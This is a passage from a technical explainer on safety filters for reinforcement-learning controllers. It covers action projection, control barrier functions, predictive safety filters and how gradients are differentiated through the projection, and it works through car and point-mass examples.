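# How Differentiable Safety Layers and Action Projection Affect Policy Gradients and Learning

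## What is a safety layer, and how does an agent learn behind one?

A safety layer, also called a safety filter, sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. The controller proposes an action, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. The filter passes a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe action, usually the nearest. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, divides the filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the unsafe ones.

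The idea does not depend on who or what proposes the action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing a model of what the pilot was trying to do.

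A filter guards a policy that is still learning by trial and error as it would guard a pilot, but it also changes the experience from which the policy learns. Engineers accept this because the alternatives protect less well during training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) points out that if safety is only part of the learning objective, the agent can still try unsafe actions, especially early on. Other methods cap the expected cost of violations, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) objects that a cap on an average still permits a rare catastrophe on a single run. A filter blocks the unsafe action itself, provided that its model of the machine is sound.

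### A car, a wall and some vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent improves its decisions by acting and observing the results. Hobbs and colleagues explain safety using the example of a car driving straight at a wall. The example here adds a charging point just in front of the wall.

The *state* $s$ is what the agent needs to know about the present, which here is the car's distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$ towards it. The *action* $a$ is the acceleration, from $-1$ (full braking) to $+1$ (full throttle). After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The car might lose one point per step until it parks at the charger, so parking sooner gives a higher total reward. A *policy* is a function that turns a state into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions. In modern systems it is usually a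 neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on. Most algorithms multiply later rewards by growing powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one, so that the distant future counts for less. Three further quantities describe how good things are on average:

- the value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy;
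- the action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards;
- the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better the action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour.

The agent does not know these functions, so it has to estimate them from experience. A learned estimate of $V$ or $Q$ is called a *critic*. Algorithms that train a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods, with the policy as the actor (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

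### Two ways to compute a policy gradient

A policy with parameters $\theta$ has expected return $J(\theta)$. A policy gradient method estimates the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ and takes a small step in the direction that increases $J$. These methods use two main formulas for the gradient, and a safety filter interferes with each in a different way.

The first applies to a deterministic policy $a = \mu_\theta(s)$, which always gives the same action in the same state. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that

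$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right].$$

This is the chain rule. The first factor is the policy's slope, which is how the action changes when the parameters change slightly. The second is the critic's slope, which is how the expected return changes when the action changes slightly. The average is over the states the policy visits. The theorem shows that no further term is needed, even though changing the policy also changes which states the car reaches.

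Suppose the car's policy is $a = \theta d$, with $\theta = 0.05$, and the car is at distance 2. The action is 0.10, and the policy's slope is 2, since raising $\theta$ raises the action by twice as much. If the critic's slope is 0.5, positive because more throttle gets the car there earlier, this state contributes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, $\theta$ rises to 0.06 and the action in this state rises to 0.12.

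The second formula applies to a stochastic policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which draws its action at random:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[A(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The gradient of the log-probability, called the *score*, points in the direction that would make the sampled action more likely. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that multiplying the score by the advantage raises the probability of better-than-average actions and lowers that of worse ones. Using $Q$ in place of $A$ would give the same gradient on average, since subtracting $V$ only makes the estimate less noisy.

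Suppose the car now draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean $\theta d = 0.10$ and standard deviation 0.05, and the critic's slope is still 0.5. A draw of 0.12 is 0.02 above the mean, so its advantage is $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$. The score with respect to the mean is the deviation divided by the variance, $0.02/0.0025 = 8$. The score with respect to $\theta$ is $d = 2$ times that, or 16. The draw's contribution to the gradient estimate is the advantage times this score, $0.01 \times 16 = 0.16$. A draw of 0.20 contributes 4, and a draw of 0.02 contributes 2.56 because its advantage and score are both negative. Over many draws the average is 1, which the deterministic formula gave in one calculation.

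That agreement is exact here because the critic's slope is constant. More generally, Silver and colleagues showed that for a wide class of policies, the stochastic gradient approaches the deterministic one as the randomness shrinks to zero. However, the deterministic formula uses the critic's slope at a single action, so a state where that slope is zero contributes nothing. The stochastic formula needs only a number for how well each sampled action turned out, so it doesn't require differentiating the critic.

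Errors in the critic carry over into both formulas. Silver and colleagues warn that when a learned critic replaces the true $Q$, it may move a deterministic policy in a direction that does not increase expected return. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias worse than noise because noise averages out with more samples, while a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however much data the agent collects.

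### Why "no violation now" is not enough

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set from the safe set, using the example of a car heading toward a wall. The constraint set contains every state in which the car is not touching the wall. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the car can still stop in time. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

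For this car the boundary between the two is easy to find. Braking at rate 1 from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$. The car is therefore safe when $v^2 \le 2d$, which at distance 2 means a speed of at most 2. In general, the set that matters is the largest set of states, free of failures, inside which some choice of actions can keep the system for ever. Control theorists call it the viability kernel or the maximal controlled-invariant safe set. Oh and colleagues write it $\Omega^*$ and use it to define the *safe action set*:

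$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

An action belongs to this set only if safety can still be guaranteed for all later times.

Suppose the car is 2 units from the wall and moving at speed 1.5, and each action lasts half a time unit. Full throttle leaves it 1.125 units from the wall at speed 2. It has not hit the wall, so a safety check that covers only the next step would allow this action. But stopping from speed 2 takes 2 units, so the car will now hit the wall at a speed of about 1.3 even under full braking. By the same arithmetic, the largest safe acceleration is about 0.14, which leaves the car at speed 1.57 with 1.23 units of road, just enough to stop. The safe action set in this state is the interval from $-1$ to about 0.14.

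The set of safe actions changes with the state. If the car had been at distance 2 with speed 2, on the edge of $\Omega^*$, full braking would have been the only safe action.

Few real machines allow such a simple calculation. Krasowski and colleagues therefore distinguish safe actions from those that a given method can verify as safe. The verified set is never larger than the safe set and is often smaller, so a filter that allows only verified actions may change safe ones. A filter is permissive if it rarely does this. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. Their definition does not specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one.

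### Raw and executed actions

At every step, the policy proposes a *raw action* $a$, and the filter $\Phi$ sends an *executed action* $\bar a = \Phi(s,a)$ to the machine. Their difference, $\bar a - a$, is the *correction*.

Krasowski and colleagues sort methods for keeping actions safe into three families. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a fallback, such as full braking, or for a random safe action. Masking restricts the policy's choices beforehand so that it cannot propose an unsafe action. *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the policy's raw action, typically by solving a small optimisation problem.

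For the car, projection caps the acceleration at 0.14. A raw action of 0.10 passes unchanged. A raw action of 0.16 becomes 0.14, a correction of $-0.02$, and a raw action of 0.80 also becomes 0.14, a correction of $-0.66$. In the last two cases, the car moves the same way and earns the same reward.

When the policy is stochastic, the filter concentrates probability on the boundary action. If the raw acceleration has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.05, about 21 per cent of the draws exceed 0.14, and the filter changes them all to 0.14. The agent therefore tries 0.14 far more often than its own distribution would suggest, while the probability of actions just inside the boundary is unchanged. Krasowski and colleagues note that this mismatch between the policy's distribution and that of the executed actions may be a problem for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's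 own actions.

The designer must also decide whether to record the raw action or the executed one. Recording the raw action keeps the data consistent with the policy that produced it. Recording the executed action captures what the machine did, but the policy may never have proposed that action. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that recording the executed action suits off-policy algorithms better, since these algorithms can learn from actions the policy didn't propose.

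### Two places to put the filter

This bookkeeping reflects the larger design choice of whether to treat the filter as part of the agent or part of the environment during learning. Either way, the policy's action passes through the filter before it reaches the machine.

**Filter-in-environment.** The filter counts as part of the world. The agent outputs a raw action, and the environment responds as if that action had caused whatever followed. Oh and colleagues formalise the result as a filtered decision process, in which the original transition probabilities $P$ and reward $r$ give way to

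$$P_\Phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\Phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\Phi(s,a) = r(s,\Phi(s,a)).$$

The critic estimates the return of raw actions, including unsafe ones, and must learn the filter's effect from data. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change, and the filter can be a black box. The same filter must stay in place after training because the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

**Filter-in-policy.** The filter counts as the last stage of the policy, which is where the name "safety layer" comes from. The agent now outputs the executed action, and the critic estimates the return of safe actions only. For a deterministic policy the chain rule gains a factor, as Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, set out:

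$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\;\nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a)\right].$$

The middle factor is the Jacobian of the filter, the matrix that describes how the executed action changes when the raw action changes slightly. To compute it, the training software has to differentiate through the filter's optimisation problem, so it cannot treat the filter as a black box. This design requires the policy's gradient to pass through the filter, so recording executed actions for the critic is not enough.

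Which placement works better depends on the algorithm and the task. With either placement, the filter's behaviour at the edge of the safe action set determines how much of the critic's gradient reaches the policy.

### Directions at the boundary

If the car can also steer, each action has two components, and we can plot it as a point with acceleration on the horizontal axis and steering on the vertical axis. If steering doesn't affect whether the car can stop in time, the boundary of the safe action set is a vertical line at acceleration 0.14, with the safe actions to its left.

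A raw action at acceleration 0.80 and steering 0.30 lies to the right of the line. Projection moves it horizontally to the nearest point on the line, (0.14, 0.30). Raising the raw acceleration to 0.90 leaves the executed action at (0.14, 0.30), because that is still the nearest point. Raising the raw steering to 0.40 instead moves the executed action by the full 0.10, to (0.14, 0.40).

In this picture, the horizontal direction is *normal* (perpendicular to the boundary) and the vertical direction is *tangential* (along the boundary). If a sharper turn allowed more throttle, the boundary would slant, and the normal direction would mix acceleration with steering. As long as the boundary was straight, the projection would still remove changes in the normal direction and keep those along the boundary.

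In the example of the car without steering, the policy had just moved from 0.10 to 0.12. If the critic's slope stays at 0.5, the next two updates bring the raw action to 0.14 and then to 0.16, which is past the boundary. Because the action has only one component, every change is now normal to the boundary. The first question is whether the policy gradient then vanishes, becomes biased, or still carries some usable information about the best safe action. The second is whether the policy learns to propose 0.14 itself or keeps proposing 0.80 and relies on the filter to brake. Both policies produce the same driving until someone changes or removes the filter.

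## How does a safety layer choose the action it lets through?

The car's safe action set was an interval ending at 0.14, which was simple enough to work out by hand. For most machines, a safety layer has to build its constraints from a model and then find the closest action that satisfies them. The second step is nearly the same in every design. Designs differ mainly in where the constraints come from, which can be a model fitted to data, a function of the state that an engineer derives, or a plan that the filter recomputes at every step.

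### A linear model learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a learning agent that never violates a constraint, even during training, on systems such as robots and data-centre cooling units. They assumed that sensors measure each quantity that has to stay within bounds, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, and they called these quantities safety signals. Let $c_i(s)$ be the present value of signal $i$ and $C_i$ its upper limit. The layer predicts the value one step later as

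$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + w_i(s)^\top u,$$

where $u$ is any candidate action. A small neural network computes the vector $w_i(s)$ from the state. Each component of $w_i(s)$ is the amount by which the signal rises per unit of the matching action component. The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the network learns from recorded single steps by minimising the squared error of its predictions. The recordings can come from an unknown controller, and Dalal and colleagues used random actions.

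Given a raw action $a$, the layer solves

$$\bar a = \arg\min_u \tfrac12\|u-a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(s) + w_i(s)^\top u \le C_i \ \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a *quadratic program* (QP), an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A constraint that holds with equality at the solution is called *active*. Dalal and colleagues assumed that at most one constraint is active at a time, which reduces the whole problem to a few lines of arithmetic. For each constraint the layer computes

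$$\lambda_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c_i(s) + w_i(s)^\top a - C_i}{\|w_i(s)\|^2}\right),$$

and the executed action is $\bar a = a - \lambda_j w_j(s)$, where $j$ is the constraint with the largest $\lambda$. The numerator is the amount by which the raw action would push the predicted signal over its limit. If no constraint is exceeded, every $\lambda_i$ is zero and the action passes unchanged.

Take an action with two components, a signal that now stands at 0 with a limit of 1, and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The constraint is

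$$0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 \le 1.$$

The raw action $(2, 1)$ gives 2, which exceeds the limit by 1. Since $w$ has length 1, $\lambda = 1$, and the executed action is $(2,1) - (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2)$. It lies on the boundary because $0.84 + 0.16 = 1$. The correction runs along $w$, the normal direction, so the action's component along the tangential direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is 1 before and after the projection.

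The result depends on how accurate the learned slopes are. If the second slope is really 1.0 instead of 0.8, the executed action $(1.4, 0.2)$ raises the signal to 1.04, which exceeds the limit even though the layer solved its problem correctly.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in 2018 on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set a ball's velocity to steer it towards a moving target, in one dimension and in three. In the other two, the agent set a spaceship's thrust to steer it to a fixed target, in a corridor and in a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a wall ended the episode. The agent learned with DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy network with the deterministic policy gradient. For each task, they trained a slope network with one hidden layer of ten neurons on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

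With the safety layer, the agent never violated a constraint in any of the ten training runs on each task. Plain DDPG violated the constraints often. So did DDPG with a penalty near the walls, even though Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalty zone and kept the best for each task. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the tasks. The spaceship earned a reward only at the target, and every collision sent it back to the start, so an agent that never collided had far more chances to find the target.

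The slope network predicted more accurately when each recorded episode repeated one random action throughout, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. Low prediction error on recorded data is therefore a poor test of a safety layer, because the layer has to be accurate for whatever actions the agent tries next.

The layer checks only the next step, which is a problem for systems with inertia. Dalal and colleagues added a margin to compensate. The ball had to stay between 0.1 and 0.9 in a region from 0 to 1, and the spaceship had to stay at least 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. For the car in the previous section, at distance 2 and speed 1.5, a margin of about 1.23 would produce the correct limit of 0.14, but it would stop a slow car from reaching the charger by the wall. A fixed margin suits systems whose actions take effect quickly, and Dalal and colleagues restricted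 their claims to such systems.

The paper describes the layer as differentiable almost everywhere but doesn't state explicitly whether the policy's update used the layer's derivative. Markgraf and colleagues later listed the method among those that let the gradient flow through the layer. The experiments don't show which treatment of the gradient works better, because they compared agents with the layer only to agents without it.

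### Several constraints at once

The assumption that only one constraint is active fails near corners, where two boundaries meet. Suppose the example also has the limit $a_1 \le 1.2$. For the raw action $(2,1)$, the two values of $\lambda$ are 1 and 0.8, so the closed form corrects only for the first constraint and returns $(1.4, 0.2)$, which violates the second. The closest action that satisfies both is the corner itself, $(1.2, 0.35)$. Dalal and colleagues reported no trouble near corners in their tasks and suggested merging intersecting constraints into one signal, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

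The general solution is to project onto the whole region that the constraints enclose. With linear constraints this region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The *KKT conditions*, the equations and inequalities that characterise the solution of a constrained optimisation problem, take a simple form here:

- the executed action satisfies every constraint;
- $a - \bar a = \sum_i \lambda_i w_i$, with every $\lambda_i \ge 0$;
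- $\lambda_i = 0$ for every constraint that is not active.

The correction is thus a combination of the normals of the active constraints. At the corner in the example, $(2,1) - (1.2, 0.35) = (0.8, 0.65)$, which equals $0.8125\,(0.6, 0.8) + 0.3125\,(1, 0)$. Both multipliers are positive, so $(1.2, 0.35)$ is the solution.

Standard solvers find this point by iteration, which takes a lot of computation when training runs many simulated environments in parallel and each needs a projection at every step. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a closed form for any number of constraints. The method starts with a guess about which constraints are active, treats those as equations, and solves for the multipliers and the action. The guess is right if no multiplier is negative and the remaining constraints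 hold. The number of possible guesses grows combinatorially with the number of constraints, but the active set rarely changes from one step to the next, so the method tries the previous one first. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the method needed to search for a new active set only 8 times in 3,000 steps.

The formula assumes that the normals of the active constraints are linearly independent and that at least one action satisfies all the constraints. The second assumption can fail even with one safety constraint, because real actuators have limits. If each component of the action must lie between $-2$ and $2$, the smallest possible value of $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$ is $-2.8$. If the signal overshoots so far that the constraint requires a value of $-3$ or less, no action within these bounds satisfies it and the QP has no solution. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained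 Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) treats this case of one linear constraint with separate bounds on each component. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a feasible action to exist, so that a controller can detect a conflict before it relies on the solver's output.

A common remedy for conflicting constraints is to add slack variables, which let the action violate a constraint but add a penalty to the objective. Mestres and colleagues did this in the aircraft simulation. The solver then always returns an action, but when the constraints conflict, that action violates at least one of them.

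Projection also needs the safe action set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions stays inside the set. Otherwise, the nearest safe action may not be unique. For example, a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has two separate intervals of safe steering angles, and a raw angle halfway between them is equally close to both. Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity for this reason, and note that designers usually replace a complicated safe set with a convex one that fits inside it. This makes the nearest safe action unique, but the filter then rejects some actions that are safe.

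### Control barrier functions

A QP projects onto whatever constraints it receives, including constraints that fail to protect the future. A *control barrier function* (CBF) is one way to derive a constraint that does. The method applies to systems whose motion is linear in the action,

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ its rate of change, $f$ the motion without any action and $g$ the effect of the action. Many robots and vehicles fit this form.

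Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function $h(x)$ that is non-negative on the safe set and zero on its boundary. By the chain rule, $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h = \underbrace{\nabla h(x)^\top f(x)}_{L_f h} + \underbrace{\nabla h(x)^\top g(x)}_{L_g h}\,u.$$

To keep the state inside, $h$ must not decrease at the boundary. Demanding $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere would achieve this, but the system could then never move closer to the boundary than it already is. The CBF condition instead allows $h$ to fall at a rate that shrinks to zero as $h$ does:

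$$L_f h + L_g h\,u + \alpha(h) \ge 0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, often a positive constant times $h$. In that case, $h$ decays no faster than exponentially, so it stays positive if it starts positive. Ames and colleagues state the general theorem: if $h$ is a valid CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set. Lipschitz continuity means that the action cannot change arbitrarily fast as the state changes.

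The condition is linear in $u$, so the filter is again a QP. For one constraint and no actuator limits it has a closed form. Let $\psi = L_f h + L_g h\,a + \alpha(h)$ be the value of the left-hand side at the raw action. Then

$$\bar a = a + \frac{\max(0, -\psi)}{\|L_g h\|^2}\,(L_g h)^\top.$$

This is the same projection as in the linear safety layer, with $-L_g h$ in place of the learned slopes. But the constraint here comes from a known model and a condition on all later times.

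Consider a point at position $x = 0.5$ that moves at a chosen speed $u$ towards a wall at position 1. The model is $\dot x = u$, so $f = 0$ and $g = 1$. With $h = 1 - x$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, we get $L_f h = 0$ and $L_g h = -1$, and the condition becomes

$$-u + (1 - x) \ge 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u \le 1 - x = 0.5.$$

A raw speed of 2 gives $\psi = -2 + 0.5 = -1.5$, so the formula returns $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. If the policy keeps outputting 2, the point slows as it approaches the wall and never reaches it.

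The point in this model can stop instantly, so a speed of 2 at $x = 0.5$ was safe as long as the point slowed down in time. The filter still changed the speed because the condition limits how fast the point may approach the boundary. A larger $\alpha$ raises this limit. With $\alpha(h) = 4h$, the limit at this position is 2, so the filter leaves the raw speed unchanged.

A permissive filter is riskier on a digital controller, which holds each action for a fixed time. If that time is 0.5, a speed of 2 carries the point to 1.5, past the wall, whereas moving at the limit from $\alpha(h) = h$ carries it only to 0.75. Mestres and colleagues note that a filter designed for continuous time may violate its constraint between updates, and that tighter versions of the condition can prevent this.

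An error in the model can have a similar effect. Suppose an unmodelled drift of 0.1 pushes the point towards the wall. At $x = 1$ the filter allows no speed towards the wall, but the drift carries the point across. If the wall is only a line on the floor, the point comes to rest at 1.1, where the filter commands a speed of $-0.1$ that cancels the drift. Outside the safe set, the CBF condition requires $h$ to increase, which pushes the point back towards the set. Ames and colleagues describe this as a practical benefit of CBFs, but it doesn't prevent a collision if the wall is solid, because the filter only pushes back after the point has crossed $x = 1$.

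Finding a valid $h$ is the harder problem. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the main practical difficulties, along with actuator limits and constraints that the action affects only indirectly. The car has both an actuator limit and an indirect constraint. Its distance $d$ from the wall changes at the rate $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so with $h = d$ the condition doesn't contain the action.

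A standard fix, the higher-order CBF, applies the same idea twice. It forms $\dot h + h = d - v$ and then requires that $d - v$ decrease at a rate no greater than its current value. For the car this gives $u \le d - 2v$. At distance 2 and speed 1.9, the limit is $-1.8$, but the brakes can deliver only $-1$, so the QP has no solution. The car can still stop in time, since full braking from speed 1.9 takes a distance of about 1.8.

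Ames and colleagues describe a construction that avoids this conflict. It fixes an evasive manoeuvre and defines $h(x)$ as the smallest safety margin the system would have while carrying it out from state $x$. If the car's manoeuvre is full braking, then $h = d - v^2/2$, the distance left once the car has stopped. The condition with $\alpha(h) = h$ becomes $-v(1+u) + h \ge 0$. Full braking satisfies this condition everywhere in the safe set, so the QP always has a solution there. At distance 2 and speed 1.9, the filter now allows accelerations up to about $-0.90$.

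This function is a short formula for the car, but most systems require simulation to compute it and its gradient, and the amount of computation grows with the number of state variables. Special classes of system allow more direct checks. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives certificates for linear systems. In one example, the filter keeps a point mass with unlimited force out of an elliptical region of positions and speeds. The certificate shows that a feasible action exists at every safe state, for any positive constant multiplying $h$.

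Even a valid CBF can keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. The filter makes the smallest correction at each moment, without accounting for later effects. If a robot heads straight for an obstacle, the filter removes its forward motion, and the robot may stop because it has no sideways motion left. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) shows simulations in which CBF filters create such stopping points beside both convex and concave obstacles. These points are stable, so the robot returns to them after a small push.

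### Filters that plan ahead

A filter can test each action by searching for a safe continuation, without deriving a formula for the safe set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) count an action as safe only if there is a backup policy that works for every state the system might reach given its uncertainty. This set is implicit because no formula describes its boundary, but an optimiser can still find the point in it closest to the raw action.

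Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this into a finite computation called a *predictive safety filter*. At each step it plans $N$ actions ahead:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - a\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),\quad x_k \in \mathcal X,\quad u_k \in \mathcal U,\quad x_N \in \mathcal S.$$

Here $f$ gives the model's next state, and $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the permitted states and actions. The terminal set $\mathcal S$ contains states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Only the first action has to be close to the raw one, and the machine executes only that action. The rest of the plan proves that a safe continuation exists.

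A longer plan makes the filter more permissive. Suppose the car is at distance 2 with speed 1.5, each step lasts half a time unit, and the terminal set requires the car to be stopped short of the wall. With three steps, the car can stop in time only by braking fully throughout, so the filter allows only an acceleration of $-1$. With four steps the largest permitted acceleration is 0, and with five it is 0.125, close to the true limit of about 0.14. Adding steps therefore reduces the number of safe actions the filter rejects, but it also makes the optimisation problem larger.

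The plan also provides a fallback. If the solver finds no full-length plan at the next step, the remainder of the previous plan is still safe, and the filter solves the problem again with a shorter horizon. If the solver still hasn't found a full-length plan by the time the old one runs out, the machine has reached the terminal set, and the known controller takes over.

That argument holds only if the model is exact. To allow for errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints, more strongly for later steps because errors accumulate, and restrict plans to regions where the model's uncertainty is low enough. They prove that the system then stays safe with a chosen probability if the errors are small enough and a plan exists at the start. In their 2018 simulation, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. It succeeded after eight episodes, or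 30 seconds of experience, without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same algorithm violated the limits without the filter.

In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The system may violate its constraints on the way back, so the method provides recovery but doesn't guarantee that the constraints always hold.

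A designer can do much of this planning in advance by computing a control-invariant set, such as the car's $v^2 \le 2d$. The filter then needs to check only one step ahead. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, the filter computes all the states that an action could lead to under bounded noise and requires them to lie inside such a set. They represent both sets as zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes described by a centre and a list of vectors, so that linear constraints can ensure that one set contains the other. The guarantee depends on the noise bound. Gros and colleagues also caution that computing a safe set explicitly can be prohibitively difficult.

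A third option is to fix the backup policy beforehand and simulate it at each step, which removes the search over plans. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a backup policy to bring the system to a safe region, then builds a projection layer that admits only actions compatible with that backup over a fixed horizon. The projection remains a QP, and every policy behind the layer is safe under the method's assumptions. However, the filter can block a safe action if this particular backup could not recover from it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such designs, compares their permissiveness directly, by the sets on which each filter stays inactive.

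All of these filters constrain the action to protect the state, and they rely on a model to connect the two. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports a case where satisfying the action constraint did not always keep the state safe. The layer kept a drone's acceleration inside an ellipse while the drone flew through a chain of cells. About two thirds of the policy's raw accelerations lay outside the ellipse, but every executed acceleration satisfied the constraint to numerical precision. Some flights still left their cell when disturbances pushed the drone.

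## How is a gradient passed back through the projection?

When the safety layer is the last stage of the policy, the policy gradient contains the Jacobian of the filter, which links changes in the raw action $a$ to changes in the executed action $\bar a$. Training software computes such factors by backpropagation, which starts from the gradient at the network's output and applies the chain rule backwards, one layer at a time. This is easy for an ordinary layer because the layer is an explicit formula, but the output of a projection is the solution of an optimisation problem, and there is usually no formula to differentiate.

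One way around this is *unrolling*, which records and differentiates every step the solver took. The more common way is *implicit differentiation*, which differentiates the conditions that the solution satisfies, regardless of how the solver found it. For a projection, these are the KKT conditions.

### Differentiating the KKT conditions

For linear constraints $w_i^\top u \le b_i$, the KKT conditions from the previous section give

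$$\bar a - a + \sum_i \lambda_i w_i = 0,$$

with $\lambda_i = 0$ for every inactive constraint.

The inactive constraints drop out. Each of them has some room to spare, so a small enough change in the raw action leaves it inactive. Stack the normals of the active constraints as the rows of a matrix $A$ (unrelated to the advantage) and their limits in a vector $b$. The conditions become a set of equations:

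$$\bar a + A^\top \lambda = a, \qquad A\bar a = b.$$

Now change the raw action by a small amount $da$. The policy gradient holds the state fixed, so $A$ and $b$ stay the same, and the changes in the other quantities satisfy

$$d\bar a + A^\top d\lambda = da, \qquad A\,d\bar a = 0.$$

According to the second equation, the executed action can only move along the boundary. To solve the system, multiply the first equation by $A$. The term $A\,d\bar a$ vanishes, which leaves $AA^\top d\lambda = A\,da$ and therefore $d\lambda = (AA^\top)^{-1}A\,da$. Substituting this back gives

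$$d\bar a = \underbrace{\left[I - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} A\right]}_{M}\,da.$$

The matrix $M$ is the Jacobian of the filter. The product $A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} A$ picks out the part of a change that lies along the normals of the active constraints, and $M$ removes that part. If no constraint is active, $M$ is the identity and the gradient passes through unchanged.

For the constraint $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 \le 1$ from the previous section, $A$ is the single row $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $AA^\top = 1$, so

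$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{bmatrix}.$$

A direct calculation confirms this. The raw action $(2, 1)$ projects to $(1.4, 0.2)$. Raising its first component by 0.1 gives $(2.1, 1)$, which projects to $(1.464, 0.152)$. The executed action moves by $(0.064, -0.048)$, which is 0.1 times the first column of $M$.

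In the backward direction, the software multiplies the critic's slope by the same matrix. Suppose the critic's slope at $(1.4, 0.2)$ is $(1, 0.5)$. The policy then receives

$$M \begin{bmatrix} 1\\ 0.5\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.4\\ -0.3\end{bmatrix},$$

which is 0.5 times the tangential direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. The critic's slope also had a component of 1 along the normal. The projection removes it, which can stall learning.

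At a corner, the projection passes back no gradient. With the additional limit $a_1 \le 1.2$, the raw action $(2, 1)$ projects to the corner $(1.2, 0.35)$. Both constraints are active there, so $A$ is a square invertible matrix and $M$ is zero. Raising the raw action to $(2.1, 1)$ does not change the executed action.

In general, each independent active constraint removes one dimension from the gradient. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) proves the corresponding result for safe action sets that are zonotopes. Where the projection is differentiable and no active constraint has a zero multiplier, the Jacobian has full rank if the raw action is safe and lower rank if it is not. A zonotope is usually described by its generating vectors rather than its faces, so the optimisation problem includes the weights on those vectors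 as extra variables. The method still works, but the linear system is larger. It can also lack a unique solution even where the projection is smooth, because different weights may describe the same action.

### Curved boundaries

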